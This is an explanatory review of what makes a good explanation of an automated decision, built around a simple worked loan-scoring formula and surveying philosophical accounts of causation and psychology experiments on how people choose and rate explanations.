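# What makes an explanation of an automated decision good: causal reasoning, fit to the recipient's goal, and joining local with global explanation

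## Explanations of automated decisions and the criteria proposed for them

Banks, employers and courts now leave many decisions about people to computer systems, or base them largely on a system's score. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program searches past cases for patterns and produces a model, a function that turns facts about a person (the inputs) into a score or verdict (the output). Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make such outputs understandable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but the need is much older. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections, already had a component for explaining its advice.

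A model can contain millions of interdependent values, and even its engineers cannot tell from them why it made a decision. Commercial secrecy sometimes makes decisions even harder to explain. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) recounts the case of Eric Loomis, a defendant whom the commercial program COMPAS had labelled at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that the label violated his right to due process because nobody could challenge a proprietary algorithm in court. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

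Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many criteria for a good explanation, and three recur. A good explanation gives causes, suits what the recipient wants to do, and connects an account of the single case with an account of the whole system.

### The parts of an explanation

Philosophers of science divide an explanation into what needs explaining, the explanandum, and what explains it, the explanans. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, takes these terms from 1948 work by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, and notes that the explanandum can be anything from one decision to the workings of a whole model. Settling the explanandum early helps avoid confusion. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied credit from why the borrower is not creditworthy, two questions that a refused borrower might easily confuse.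 A model can predict defaults well from proxies that have little to do with why people default, so a correct answer about the system may leave the question about the borrower unanswered.

An explanation also needs a recipient. This is often the decision subject, the person the decision is about, but it may also be a loan officer, an auditor or an engineer. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) argue that whether a text or diagram counts as an explanation depends on its content together with what the recipient already knows, the situation, and what the recipient is trying to achieve. For example, a page of code may explain a refusal to the engineer who maintains the system but not to the applicant.

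### One refusal, explained four ways

Take a lender that scores every applicant with a single formula:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt ratio

Income is in thousands of pounds a year, the debt ratio is debts as a percentage of income, and the lender approves applicants who score 45 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt ratio of 40% scores 40 + 15 − 16 = 39, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant, with £40,000 and 30%, scores 40 + 20 − 12 = 48 and gets the loan. Real lenders' models are rarely this simple, but anyone can check an explanation of this one by hand.

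A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. These effects are measured from a starting point, and the average applicant is a natural choice. Replacing the average income with the refused applicant's lowers the score from 48 to 43, and replacing the average debt ratio as well lowers it to 39. Income contributes −5 and debt −4, which add up to the nine-point difference between this applicant and the average. Starting with debt gives the same two numbers because the formula adds its terms. In models whose inputs interact, the order matters, so the widely used Shapley value averages an input's effect over every possible order.

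Even for the simple formula, the attribution depends on the starting point. If the starting point is a successful applicant with the same 40% debt ratio as the refused applicant and an income of £42,000, the attribution becomes −6 for income and zero for debt.

Some methods report weights instead of contributions. A weight is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For this lender, the weights are 0.5 for each £1,000 and −0.4 for each percentage point, and they are the same for every applicant. In most machine-learning models, the weights vary with the input values. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates this with insects. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will still think so if told it has three wings, since it has probably lost one. If told it has two, they may well decide it is a fly, so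 no single weight for the number of wings captures both reactions.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to be different. The refused applicant is six points short. An income of £42,000 would have closed the gap, as would a debt ratio of 25% or many combinations of the two, such as an income of £36,000 with a debt ratio of 32.5%. All of these explanations are true, which raises the question of which to give.

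A *rule* covers a set of cases. For example, this lender refuses anyone with an income under £42,000 and a debt ratio of 40% or more. This rule has no exceptions, but rules that researchers extract from complicated models usually have some.

A *worked case* compares this applicant with another, such as someone with £31,000 and 39% who scored 39.9 and also failed. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that a program can find such cases for a complex model by using the model itself to measure how similar past cases are and choosing the closest.

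The attribution, the counterfactual and the worked case are all local explanations, meaning that each explains why the model gave one particular output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. For this lender, the formula itself is a global explanation, and so is the equivalent rule that the lender approves whenever income in thousands is at least 10 plus 0.8 times the debt ratio. Nobody can understand a large neural network from its formula, so researchers fit a simpler model to the network, either over the whole range of inputs or only near one case. A local approximation can be accurate where it was fitted and badly wrong elsewhere, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that it misleads people who do not know its limits.

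### Faithful, well liked, useful

People may call an explanation good for its faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the model does), its perceived quality (how good recipients say it is), or its usefulness (what it enables recipients to do).

A letter that blamed the refusal on unstable employment would be unfaithful, because the formula does not include employment history. Martens and colleagues use nearly the same example. The applicant might still find the letter convincing, especially after a recent change of job. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warned of this problem, imagining a system that used the language model GPT-3 to produce plausible explanations that would satisfy users whether or not they were true. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that true explanations can also mislead, because a format that is very easy to follow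 can lead people to infer things that the explanation does not contain.

The loan attribution shows how easily that happens. The figures −5 and −4 are faithful, but an applicant who reads them may conclude that income is the main problem and spend two years raising it to the average of £40,000. The score is then 44, and the lender refuses again. Lowering the debt ratio to the average instead gives 43, which is also too low. The attribution measured distance from the average applicant, but the applicant needed to know the distance from the approval threshold of 45.

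Recipients also find it hard to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that people who see a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explaining program has failed or the model is flawed. If the refused applicant's letter had cited a postcode, the letter might have been wrong, or the model might have used the postcode when it should not have. Dembinsky and colleagues add that an explanation's plausibility to people need not match its faithfulness to the model.

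### What people expect of one another's explanations

Most of the proposed criteria come from studies of how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) did the most to bring these studies to computer scientists. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations. In Miller's view, the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

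Miller drew out four findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, so an explanation has to address a contrast case, the alternative the questioner has in mind. They expect only one or two causes, not all of them, and biases affect which ones they pick. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. And they explain things in something like a conversation, in which the explainer bases the explanation on what the other person seems to believe already.

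The right explanation depends on what the decision is contrasted with. If the refused applicant asks "why refused instead of approved?", both income and debt are fair answers. If the applicant asks "why did you refuse me and approve my colleague, who earns the same?", and the colleague has a debt ratio of 25%, then debt is the whole answer, even though the model and the applicant are the same. A statistical generalisation, such as that most people with this applicant's debt ratio fail, may be true, but Miller finds that it leaves people dissatisfied unless it comes with a cause that accounts for it.

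Miller argues, without demonstrating it, that these findings carry over to machines because people tend to treat artificial agents as somewhat human and so will expect the kind of explanations they get from humans. That seems plausible for a chatbot and less obviously so for a refusal letter. According to *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which summarises Miller's review, people judge explanations partly by their simplicity, generality and coherence with what they already believe. A false explanation can have all three qualities, so people's preferences are evidence of perceived quality, and a separate argument is needed to show that the explanations they prefer are faithful or useful.

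Mueller and colleagues covered much of the same ground a few months later, with more attention to computer systems and to the explicit question "What makes for a good explanation?" They report that people prefer causal and mechanistic explanations of events to purely correlational ones, that contrastive answers are often simpler and more helpful than a full causal analysis, and that how good an explanation is depends on the context and the recipient's goals. They also discuss a distinction that Miller largely set aside. People learning to use a system want to know how it works, and once they are using it they want to know why it did what it just did.

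The reviewers' table lists eight "goodness" features of explanations, including soundness, appropriate detail, clarity, completeness and usefulness. They concede that these features conflict with each other. A complete explanation, for example, would answer every question a user might have, from how the system works to how to get around its failures, but most users have only one or two of these questions. The reviewers also qualify veridicality, or agreement with an ideal model of the system, by noting that inaccurate explanations sometimes work better for some people and purposes.

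In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues describe the psychology as a list of hypotheses rather than a theory. Researchers had tested most of these hypotheses on college students with simplified problems or on schoolchildren. The review found no experiments with AI systems that compared good explanations with deliberately deficient ones. Researchers had assumed that explanations should be correct or complete, and had built them accordingly. In 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues still found many studies that supported their explanations with a few hand-picked examples.

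### What an explanation has to do for the person refused

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018), by a computer scientist and a philosopher, instead starts from automated decisions themselves to reach its criteria. It begins with someone who asks a bank why it refused a loan and hears that the algorithm returned a "no". Besold and Uckelman argue that this is a reason in the way that "because I said so" is a reason why a child may not have more sweets. It doesn't explain the refusal, because the person who hears it understands no more than before.

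More generally, a true reason is not always an explanation. A car may be red because it reflects light of a certain wavelength, because someone painted it red, or because the dealer had no other colour in stock. All of these may be true, but which of them explains anything depends on whether the question comes up in a physics lesson or in a chat about a friend's odd choice of car. According to Besold and Uckelman, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It must approximate the truth but need not be strictly true, as with superseded models of the atom, which explained a good deal in their day.

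From this analysis and from earlier literature they arrive at four desiderata:

- *Communicative effectiveness*: users can understand the explanation and its consequences well enough to adapt what they do.
- *Sufficient accuracy*: the explanation is accurate enough for the system, the user and the context, and may give up some accuracy to be easier to follow.
- *Sufficient truth*: it is truthful enough, though it may leave things out, as a doctor does who spares a patient worrying and irrelevant detail.
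- *Epistemic satisfaction*: the user feels that the search for an explanation is over.

Besold and Uckelman draw communicative effectiveness and sufficient accuracy from the literature, and add sufficient truth and epistemic satisfaction themselves. Requiring satisfaction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. They cite with approval the view that explanations should not be required to inspire trust, because trust is too subjective, but the feeling that one's question has been answered is hardly less subjective. An applicant may also feel satisfied by the fictitious letter about unstable employment. The other three desiderata are meant to exclude that letter, but Besold and Uckelman expressly leave open how much truth is sufficient, which a lender with something to hide could exploit.

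Watson argued in a 2021 thesis that explanations of algorithms should be causal, pragmatic and severely tested, and that the leading tools largely ignored all three requirements. Watson uses "pragmatic" much as Besold and Uckelman do, to mean that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why. The new requirement is severe testing. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have exposed the claim had it been false. Suppose a program reports that each additional percentage point in an applicant's debt ratio lowers the score by 0.4 points. Checking this against only the applicant whose score it was meant to explain is a weak test. A much better test is to change the debt ratio of a thousand applicants and record how often the claim fails.

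There was good reason to propose criteria for these explanations, because they can change with how a program computes them. Watson reproduces an example in which a program fits straight lines to the same curve at the same point and gets very different lines, depending only on how wide a neighbourhood it samples. The problem persists in approximate Shapley values. Martens and colleagues describe a credit decision for which these values single out different "important" inputs when someone reruns the program with a new random seed.

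Watson also gives the recipient a formal role, which is to set limits on how much error, complexity and irrelevance they will accept. An explanation is satisfactory when it falls below all three limits. An auditor might tolerate great complexity but almost no error, while a borrower with ten minutes to spare might accept more error but little complexity.

### Where the lists agree

| Source | Causes | Recipient's goal | Local and global | Truth |
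|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | People prefer them to statistics | Explainers select causes to suit the question and the listener | Concentrates on single events | Matters, but the likeliest explanation is not always the best |
| Mueller and colleagues | People prefer them to correlations | Goodness depends on it | Users need each at different stages | Desirable, with exceptions |
| Besold and Uckelman | Not a separate criterion | An explanation must help the user to act | A distinction, not a criterion | Sufficient, not perfect |
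| Watson | Required | Required | Separate methods for each | Severe tests |

All four give the recipient's purposes a part in deciding what counts as good. The loan example produced a dozen true statements about one refusal, and choosing among them requires considering the person asking as well as the truth. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reports that pragmatists hold that no explanation is ideal in every context. Traditionalists believe in an ideal full explanation and treat the choice of what to pass on as a matter of good communication. Mittelstadt observes that both camps can accept a distinction between an explanation's causal validity and its meaningfulness to an audience. That distinction may be enough for designing a refusal letter.

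Causes recur because recipients need to know them for most of what they want to do. Suppose that the lender's refused applicants tend to drive older cars. The correlation could be real, but an applicant who bought a new car because of it would gain nothing, since the formula doesn't include cars. People need to know what the output depends on to get a different result or contest the one they have.

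These sources offer less support for joining local and global explanation. They distinguish the two far more often than they recommend combining them. Besold and Uckelman note that an explanation given before a decision can normally deal only with the mechanism, while one given afterwards can also deal with the individual case. Mueller and colleagues come closest to an argument for combining them when they remark that nobody had yet shown that exploring particular cases is always enough to produce a global understanding. It might not be, because an applicant who sees only the figures −5 and −4 cannot tell whether the lender scores everyone by the same formula. An applicant who sees only the formula has to do some arithmetic to find out what went wrong in their own case.

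The sources disagree about how true an explanation must be, and the disagreement has not narrowed. Besold and Uckelman accepted an approximation, but *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to a target group's understanding. Under that definition, a simplified account with small errors does not count as an explanation.

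There is also no agreed standard that could settle such disputes. Besold and Uckelman offer their four desiderata for discussion, and Mittelstadt reviews more than a dozen proposed characteristics, from novelty to stability, and calls common standards "nascent". Dembinsky and colleagues compared some thirty earlier reviews and found that they used different sets of criteria, or none. Their own framework sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups under seven headings: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Neither causation nor the recipient's goal is a heading. The goal is missing partly by design, because the framework covers only measures that need no human participants, but its absence still shows how much the choice of criteria depends on what researchers in a field find easy to measure.

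The agreement that does exist, on causes and on the recipient's goals, is also less impressive than the number of sources suggests, because the sources rely in good part on the same studies. Mueller and colleagues repeatedly cite an earlier version of Miller's review, and both reviews and Besold and Uckelman's paper draw on experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and co-workers.

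## Causal reasoning: what it means for an explanation to give causes, and whether people value it

Researchers who ask for causal explanations seldom say what they mean by a cause. The account that philosophers of science use most comes from a 2003 book by James Woodward. It says that one thing causes another if some *intervention* on the first would change the second. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside without disturbing anything else that affects the outcome. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down would not bring on rain, so the needle does not cause the storm.

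Interventions on a lending formula are easy to carry out. Changing the refused applicant's debt ratio to 25%, while keeping the income at £30,000, raises the score from 39 to 45 and turns the refusal into an approval. The debt ratio is therefore a *model-level cause* of the refusal, meaning an input whose change alters the model's output when the other inputs stay fixed. Losing a job is a *world-level cause*, which can also lead to a refusal, but only through its effects on the income and debts that go into the formula.

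On Woodward's account, an explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the outcome, and a statement of the cause's actual value. Both must be at least roughly true, and together they must imply what happened. The generalisation must also correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value of the cause that an intervention could produce. The lender's formula and threshold, together with the applicant's two figures, meet these conditions. They give a score of 39 and a refusal, and if the income is changed to £42,000, the formula and threshold correctly give an approval. For Woodward, this explains the refusal because it shows the recipient what would have happened had things been different.

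A single counterfactual can be almost useless without a generalisation behind it. Suppose someone throws a ball through a window. If the Earth had been far more massive, the ball would have hit the ground before reaching the window, but knowing this helps only a person who understands gravity. "With an income of £42,000 you would have got the loan" is much more helpful because the applicant can guess the rule behind it, that more income means a better score. That guess is right for this lender. If a different model raised the score with income only up to a point and then lowered it, the same sentence could be true even though the applicant's guess was wrong.

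### Why deriving the decision is not enough

An older account, developed mainly by Carl Hempel, treats an explanation as an argument. General laws and particular facts explain an event if the event follows deductively from them. This account seems at first to suit automated decisions, since a model is a function and its output always follows from its inputs.

But a derivation is not always an explanation. The lender refuses everyone who has an income under £42,000, has a debt ratio of 40% or more, and applies on a weekday. That rule has no exceptions, and it implies that such an applicant who applied on a Tuesday would be refused, although the day made no difference. Derivations can also run in both directions. Anyone can deduce that the applicant earns £30,000 from the score of 39 and the debt ratio of 40%, but the score does not explain the salary. Philosophers make the same point with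 a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow, given the angle of the sun. The shadow does not explain the pole's height, even though each length can be calculated from the other. Interventions settle both lending cases, because changing the day does not change the refusal and overwriting the score does not change the salary.

The two accounts are closer than this suggests. Lombrozo's 2006 review, *The structure and function of explanations*, observes that someone who blames a forest fire on lightning cites a cause but also assumes a regularity, that lightning can start fires. Woodward's account also requires regularities, but adds that they must still hold when someone intervenes.

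### Deeper and shallower explanations

One correct alternative is enough to meet Woodward's minimum. Philosophers who accept the account call an explanation *deeper* when it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened otherwise. For the refused applicant, the statement about £42,000 answers one such question. "Anyone with a debt ratio of 40% needs at least £42,000" covers every income, but only one debt ratio. The rule that income in thousands must reach 10 plus 0.8 times the debt ratio covers every applicant to this lender. A still broader statement, that lenders generally mark people down for heavy debts, covers other lenders too but is too imprecise for anyone to work out a particular decision from it.

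An explanation needs more than coverage and accuracy. A table of a lender's decisions for every combination of income and debt would have both, but hardly anyone would learn from it why the lender refuses people. The choice of variables also matters. A common example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and now pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also covers what the bird would do with a crimson card.

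A more abstract variable does not always give a better explanation. Laura Franklin-Hall argued that if it did, the best explanation of the pigeon's pecking would be that it met something stimulating, where "stimulating" means red, or edible, or a tickle under the chin, or anything else that makes it peck. Thomas Blanchard replied that a good variable must also be specific, meaning that it leaves out alternatives with no bearing on the case. A lender's statement that "Your application did not meet our criteria" has the same problem as "stimulating". It is true of every person the lender refuses, and it lumps together all the ways of failing without identifying the one that applied.

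### Choosing which causes to mention

Under interventionism, the refusal has far too many causes to include in a letter. It depended on the applicant's income and debts, on both weights in the formula, on the threshold, on the lender's decision to use a scoring system and on the applicant's decision to apply. A suitable change to any of these would have prevented it. *Causal Explanation*, a review by Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, gives the more extreme example of the big bang, which nobody cites to explain today's inflation rate. Picking the causes worth mentioning is called causal selection, and people seem to do it in two steps.

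People choose which causes to give by comparing what happened with a contrast case, and keep only the causes that differ between the two. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva's example is a woman called Ava who slips on the stairs. Her shoes may explain why she slipped and Boris did not, but they don't explain why she slipped on the stairs and not on the landing, because she was wearing the same shoes in both places. Suppose that the loan applicant had the same income and debts last year, when the threshold was 38, and got a loan. If the applicant asks "why did you refuse me this year and not last year?", income and debts don't explain the difference because they have not changed. The threshold is the whole answer, although almost anyone else asking about a refusal would treat it as background. If the applicant asks only why the loan was refused rather than approved, income and debts both stay in the explanation.

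Experimental evidence suggests that the contrast people have in mind affects which causes they cite. Psychologists had long reported that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe experiments in which Ann McGill changed the contrast that participants had in mind, and this difference disappeared.

Among the causes that remain, people prefer abnormal ones. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts and ordinary speakers use the word "cause" for what departs from normal in a situation and treat the rest as mere conditions. A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people name the lightning as the cause because forests always have oxygen. In a laboratory where technicians keep oxygen out, an oxygen leak would be the obvious explanation of a fire.

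Denis Hilton's experiment with a broken watch, also described in Lombrozo and Vasilyeva's review, fits this pattern. Participants read that the watch broke because a hammer hit it, and rated this explanation as fairly good, relevant and probably true. After learning that the blow was part of a routine test at a watch factory, they rated the explanation as less good and less relevant, but still probably true. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva suggest that the factory setting changed the contrast, so people now wondered why this watch broke when other watches survive the test. If so, the two steps are not fully separate, and normality matters partly because it affects what people compare the case with.

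For the refused applicant, the threshold and the weights are normal because they are the same for everyone. The applicant's income is £10,000 below average and their debt ratio is ten points above average. Which is more abnormal depends on how much applicants vary. If incomes typically differ from the average by £20,000 and debt ratios by only five points, the income is unremarkable and the debt ratio is unusual, so most people would blame the debts. The feature attribution for the same refusal ranked income first, with −5 for income and −4 for debt. Neither ranking is mistaken, because the attribution measures how far each input moved the score, while people's choice reflects how surprising each input is.

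A cause can also be abnormal because it breaks a rule. If a clerk had ignored the lender's procedures and entered debts that the applicant had already repaid, most people would name that as the cause and hardly mention the applicant's income. The applicant would probably want that answer too. Without such an error, though, naming only the abnormal cause would be a poor guide to action, because lowering the debt ratio to the average would not get the applicant the loan.

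### Whether people want few causes or many

When people try to explain something, they look for causes, and especially for mechanisms, the steps by which a cause produces its effect. Lombrozo's 2006 review covers a study in which people who had to find out why an event happened overwhelmingly asked about possible mechanisms and were much less interested in what tends to accompany such events. In another study, children and adults learned that cars of a certain size and colour used less fuel. They credited the size and ignored the colour, but were more willing to consider colour once they heard how it might matter, for instance by affecting the driver's mood.

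It is harder to establish how many causes people want. In the 2016 review *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo argues that children and adults favour simple, broad explanations. The best-known evidence on simplicity is an experiment about diseases on an alien planet. Participants learned how common the diseases were and had to explain an alien's two symptoms, either by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that cause one each. When the two explanations were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. A majority found the pair more satisfying only once it was ten times more likely. The preference for simplicity disappeared when the experimenter told participants which explanation was more likely.

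Later, *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reported four experiments in which people judged explanations by the number of unexplained causes rather than the total number of causes. Suppose that a patient's weight loss comes from a poor appetite and the fatigue from insomnia. Adding that depression produced both the poor appetite and the insomnia raises the number of causes from two to three, but leaves only one unexplained. Participants chose explanations with this structure more often than the probabilities warranted. A loan applicant might likewise welcome the explanation that losing a job cut their income and drove up their debt ratio. The lender could not get that explanation from its formula, because the job loss is a world-level cause.

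The evidence on breadth is weaker. To explain a woman's nausea, weight gain and fatigue, people prefer pregnancy, which accounts for all three symptoms, to a stomach virus, which accounts only for the nausea. As Lombrozo points out, that may be only because the three symptoms are stronger evidence of a pregnancy than of a virus. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people studied eight imaginary creatures that belonged to two groups. Body shape sorted six of the eight correctly, and a subtler difference in the feet sorted them all. Participants asked to explain why each creature belonged to its group found the complete rule more often than those who described the creatures, thought aloud or studied freely. But when the creatures followed no such rule, the explainers learned more slowly and made more mistakes, apparently because they kept looking for one. People who study a complicated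 model's decisions could easily do the same.

Four psychologists then found a preference for complexity in how people judged explanations written for one another. They took 24 answers to eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum. Each of 235 participants read one answer, rated how good an explanation it was, and then rated it on 20 other attributes. The same psychologists, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, later published further experiments in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*.

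More complex explanations tended to be better, with ratings of complexity correlating with quality at 0.49. The number of independent starting causes, which the researchers counted by drawing a causal diagram of each answer, correlated with quality at 0.64. The correlations were stronger for how well the parts fitted together (0.82) and how well the answer was written (0.79).

Writers who know more causes may also write better, so the researchers ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of the number of mechanisms. For each of six questions, they prepared two explanations that cited entirely different mechanisms and a third that joined the two. Ninety people each read one version per question. For all six questions, the joined version scored higher than the pooled ratings of its two halves, and 75 of the 90 participants gave joined explanations higher ratings on average. No joined explanation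 scored lower than either of its halves, even when it cited more mechanisms than participants had said beforehand a good answer needed.

### Why the experiments disagree

Participants in the alien experiments had to diagnose by deciding which explanation of the symptoms was true. Either explanation would fully account for the symptoms, so a second disease only made an explanation less likely. Readers of the Reddit answers, by contrast, did not have to judge whether the causes were real and seem to have taken them on trust. One answer attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly. The researchers proposed that the ratings were higher because each new cause makes the outcome seem more inevitable to a reader who accepts them all.

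*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* reports five studies that support a similar idea. People treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts well. Which cue has more influence depends on the situation. Participants favoured simplicity more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when they only sometimes did, and more for physical systems than for social ones. This fits the other results quite well, since the alien diseases always produced their effects and the Reddit questions were mostly about society.

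The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged. In an experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found the strongest preference when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as in the alien experiment. The preference was modest when the two causes had to work together to produce a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. The refusal resembles the second case more than the first, since income and debt jointly produce one score.

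In five later experiments (2023), Zemla and colleagues found that people judge explanations differently when these include mechanisms, and that the preference for simple explanations then weakens. An explanation with more causes can include more information about how things work, which makes people feel they understand more, though they may not.

Some of the preference for simplicity is just a mistake. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, use the example of an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Fault A would cause both problems, while faults B and C would cause one each. Suppose that the faults are independent and that each is present in 80% of such clocks. If people compare "A" (80%) with "B and C" (64%), the simpler explanation wins. But if the question is whether the clock has A alone or B and C without A, the absences count as well:

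- A, without B or C: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%
- B and C, without A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%

The complex explanation is now four times as likely. If each fault is present in only 20% of clocks, the same calculation makes the simple explanation four times as likely, so ignoring absences often does no harm. In three studies with 982 people in total, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that participants tended to ignore absent causes even when the explanations listed them. The error shrank when the researchers gave people a reason to think about the absences. *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, an article in Neuroscience News, covers experiments on 2,820 people that agree with this. Participants preferred simple causes when they had no statistical information, but the preference often weakened or reversed when they had some.

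A lender explaining a refusal has the formula, so like the Reddit writers and unlike the alien doctors, it knows which causes operated. The experiments therefore support naming both income and debt and saying how they combine, and give the lender little reason to name only income for simplicity. This need not conflict with Miller's finding that people expect only one or two causes, since the loan decision has two. It is much less clear how people would respond to an explanation that listed forty of a model's inputs, and a few paragraphs on Reddit are poor evidence about that.

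### Tests with AI decisions

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed and Goldman (2022) tested causal explanations of a simulated car's successive decisions. The car's program was a Markov decision process, a model of possible states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the rewards for doing so. Their method altered parts of this process to find which ones changed the car's action. They compared it with three older methods that use rules of thumb to choose what to mention.

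The 189 participants, from the US and Canada, watched three short clips and ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre, all beginning "The car did this because…". They ranked causal explanations above heuristic ones that gave the same type of information, whether that was facts about the situation, rewards or probabilities. But the type of information also mattered a great deal. Participants ranked the heuristic explanation that cited facts about the situation above the causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. Their driving habits made no difference to the results.

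The study's example suggests another reason for the preference. The heuristic method's explanation was that the car had moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal method's explanation added that a collision in the left lane was an estimated two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The second explanation is obviously better, but it also gives three facts instead of one, and people may have preferred it for being more complete, as the readers of joined explanations did. The rankings also measure only perceived quality, not whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

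Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones in experiments published in 2023. Participants saw an algorithm decide whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read a causal explanation, that drinking five units had put the person over the limit. Others read a counterfactual explanation, that the person would have been under the limit after three units, and some read no explanation. According to *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying.

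By Woodward's definition, both sentences cite the same cause, the amount of alcohol, so the result does not show that people place little value on causes. The counterfactual also gives a value at which the decision would have changed, which readers of the "causal" sentence have to work out. The result supports Woodward's view that information about alternatives is what people want from a cause.

Gyevnar and colleagues doubted that the advantage would carry over to complicated machines that people might think of as having goals. They made 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, and asked 54 people to explain what a blue car did in seven of them. They told half of the writers that the car was self-driving. For each scene, all the writers answered separate questions designed to produce a description, a purpose ("it slowed down to keep pedestrians safe"), a mechanism ("pedestrians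 were crossing") and a counterfactual ("without the pedestrians it would have driven on"). Another 382 people rated the 986 usable explanations, leaving out the descriptions, for detail, satisfaction, completeness and whether they helped the reader judge when to trust the car.

Explanations written to answer the purpose question scored significantly higher than those written to answer the counterfactual one. People rated an explanation more highly the more it seemed to concern the car's goals, and this predicted perceived quality and trustworthiness better than anything else the researchers measured. People were as ready to attribute mental states to a self-driving car as to a human driver. Mechanistic explanations also did well. In a scene where the car stopped at a crossing, a purpose explanation was rated 4.8, only slightly higher than a mechanistic one at 4.78.

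The study's design probably put the counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage. For these, writers had to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, which is not quite the same as explaining what it did, and some could not think of any such change for certain scenes. The purpose question, why the car took these actions "over different actions", already contained a contrast. The writers also knew where the car was going, while the people who rated the explanations did not, so explanations that mentioned the goal may have given the raters new information. The study is good evidence that people like to be told the purpose of a self-driving car's actions, but weaker evidence against counterfactuals in general.

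A purpose lies in the future, but it is usually taken to stand for an earlier cause, such as a designer's intention or a program that selects actions by their expected results. An experiment by Lombrozo and Susan Carey, which Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe, suggests that most people accept a purpose as an explanation only if it helped to bring about the thing being explained. Participants read about genetically engineered gophers whose pointy claws damage the roots of weeds, and judged whether the gophers had pointy claws "because" these damage weed roots. They readily agreed when the engineer had wanted to destroy weeds. They agreed less when the engineer had kept the claws only because farmers liked them, without knowing why they did, and hardly at all when the claws were an accident.

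So the driving study, too, compares different kinds of causal explanation. A lending formula with two inputs is more like the alcohol test than a car in traffic. "To limit our losses from unpaid loans" might explain why the lender has a threshold, but it would be equally true of every refusal, so it wouldn't help the refused applicant understand their own.

### Explanations that do not give causes

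Some philosophers deny that good explanations have to be causal, and they most often take their examples from mathematics. Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg goes through a square hole in a board but not through a round one. The shapes seem to explain this without reference to the forces between the peg and the board, though Lombrozo and Vasilyeva note that philosophers disagree on whether this case is non-causal.

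The lending formula raises the same kind of puzzle, because a good explanation of some of its refusals is a piece of arithmetic. Nobody with an income under £10,000 can get a loan, however few debts they have. A debt ratio cannot fall below zero, so the score cannot exceed 40 plus half the income in thousands of pounds, which is less than 45 for these applicants.

A defender of the causal view can point out that much of the arithmetic concerns possible interventions. Some of these people could get loans if their income rose or if the 40 in the formula became 41. But the explanation also depends on the fact that no intervention could produce a negative debt ratio. Woodward allowed that when no intervention corresponds to a what-if question, the answer might be a non-causal explanation. This concession seems right, and it barely weakens the criterion, because applicants mostly want to know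 about things that somebody could change.

Explanations that cite a category are harder to classify as causal or non-causal. Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham found that people accept "because it's a dog" as a reason why an animal has four legs, but reject "because it's a barn" as a reason why a building is red, even though most barns are red. They argued that having four legs is part of being a dog, and that this part-whole relation explains without being causal. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva consider the evidence inconclusive because people may take "dog" to stand for some hidden cause that all dogs share.

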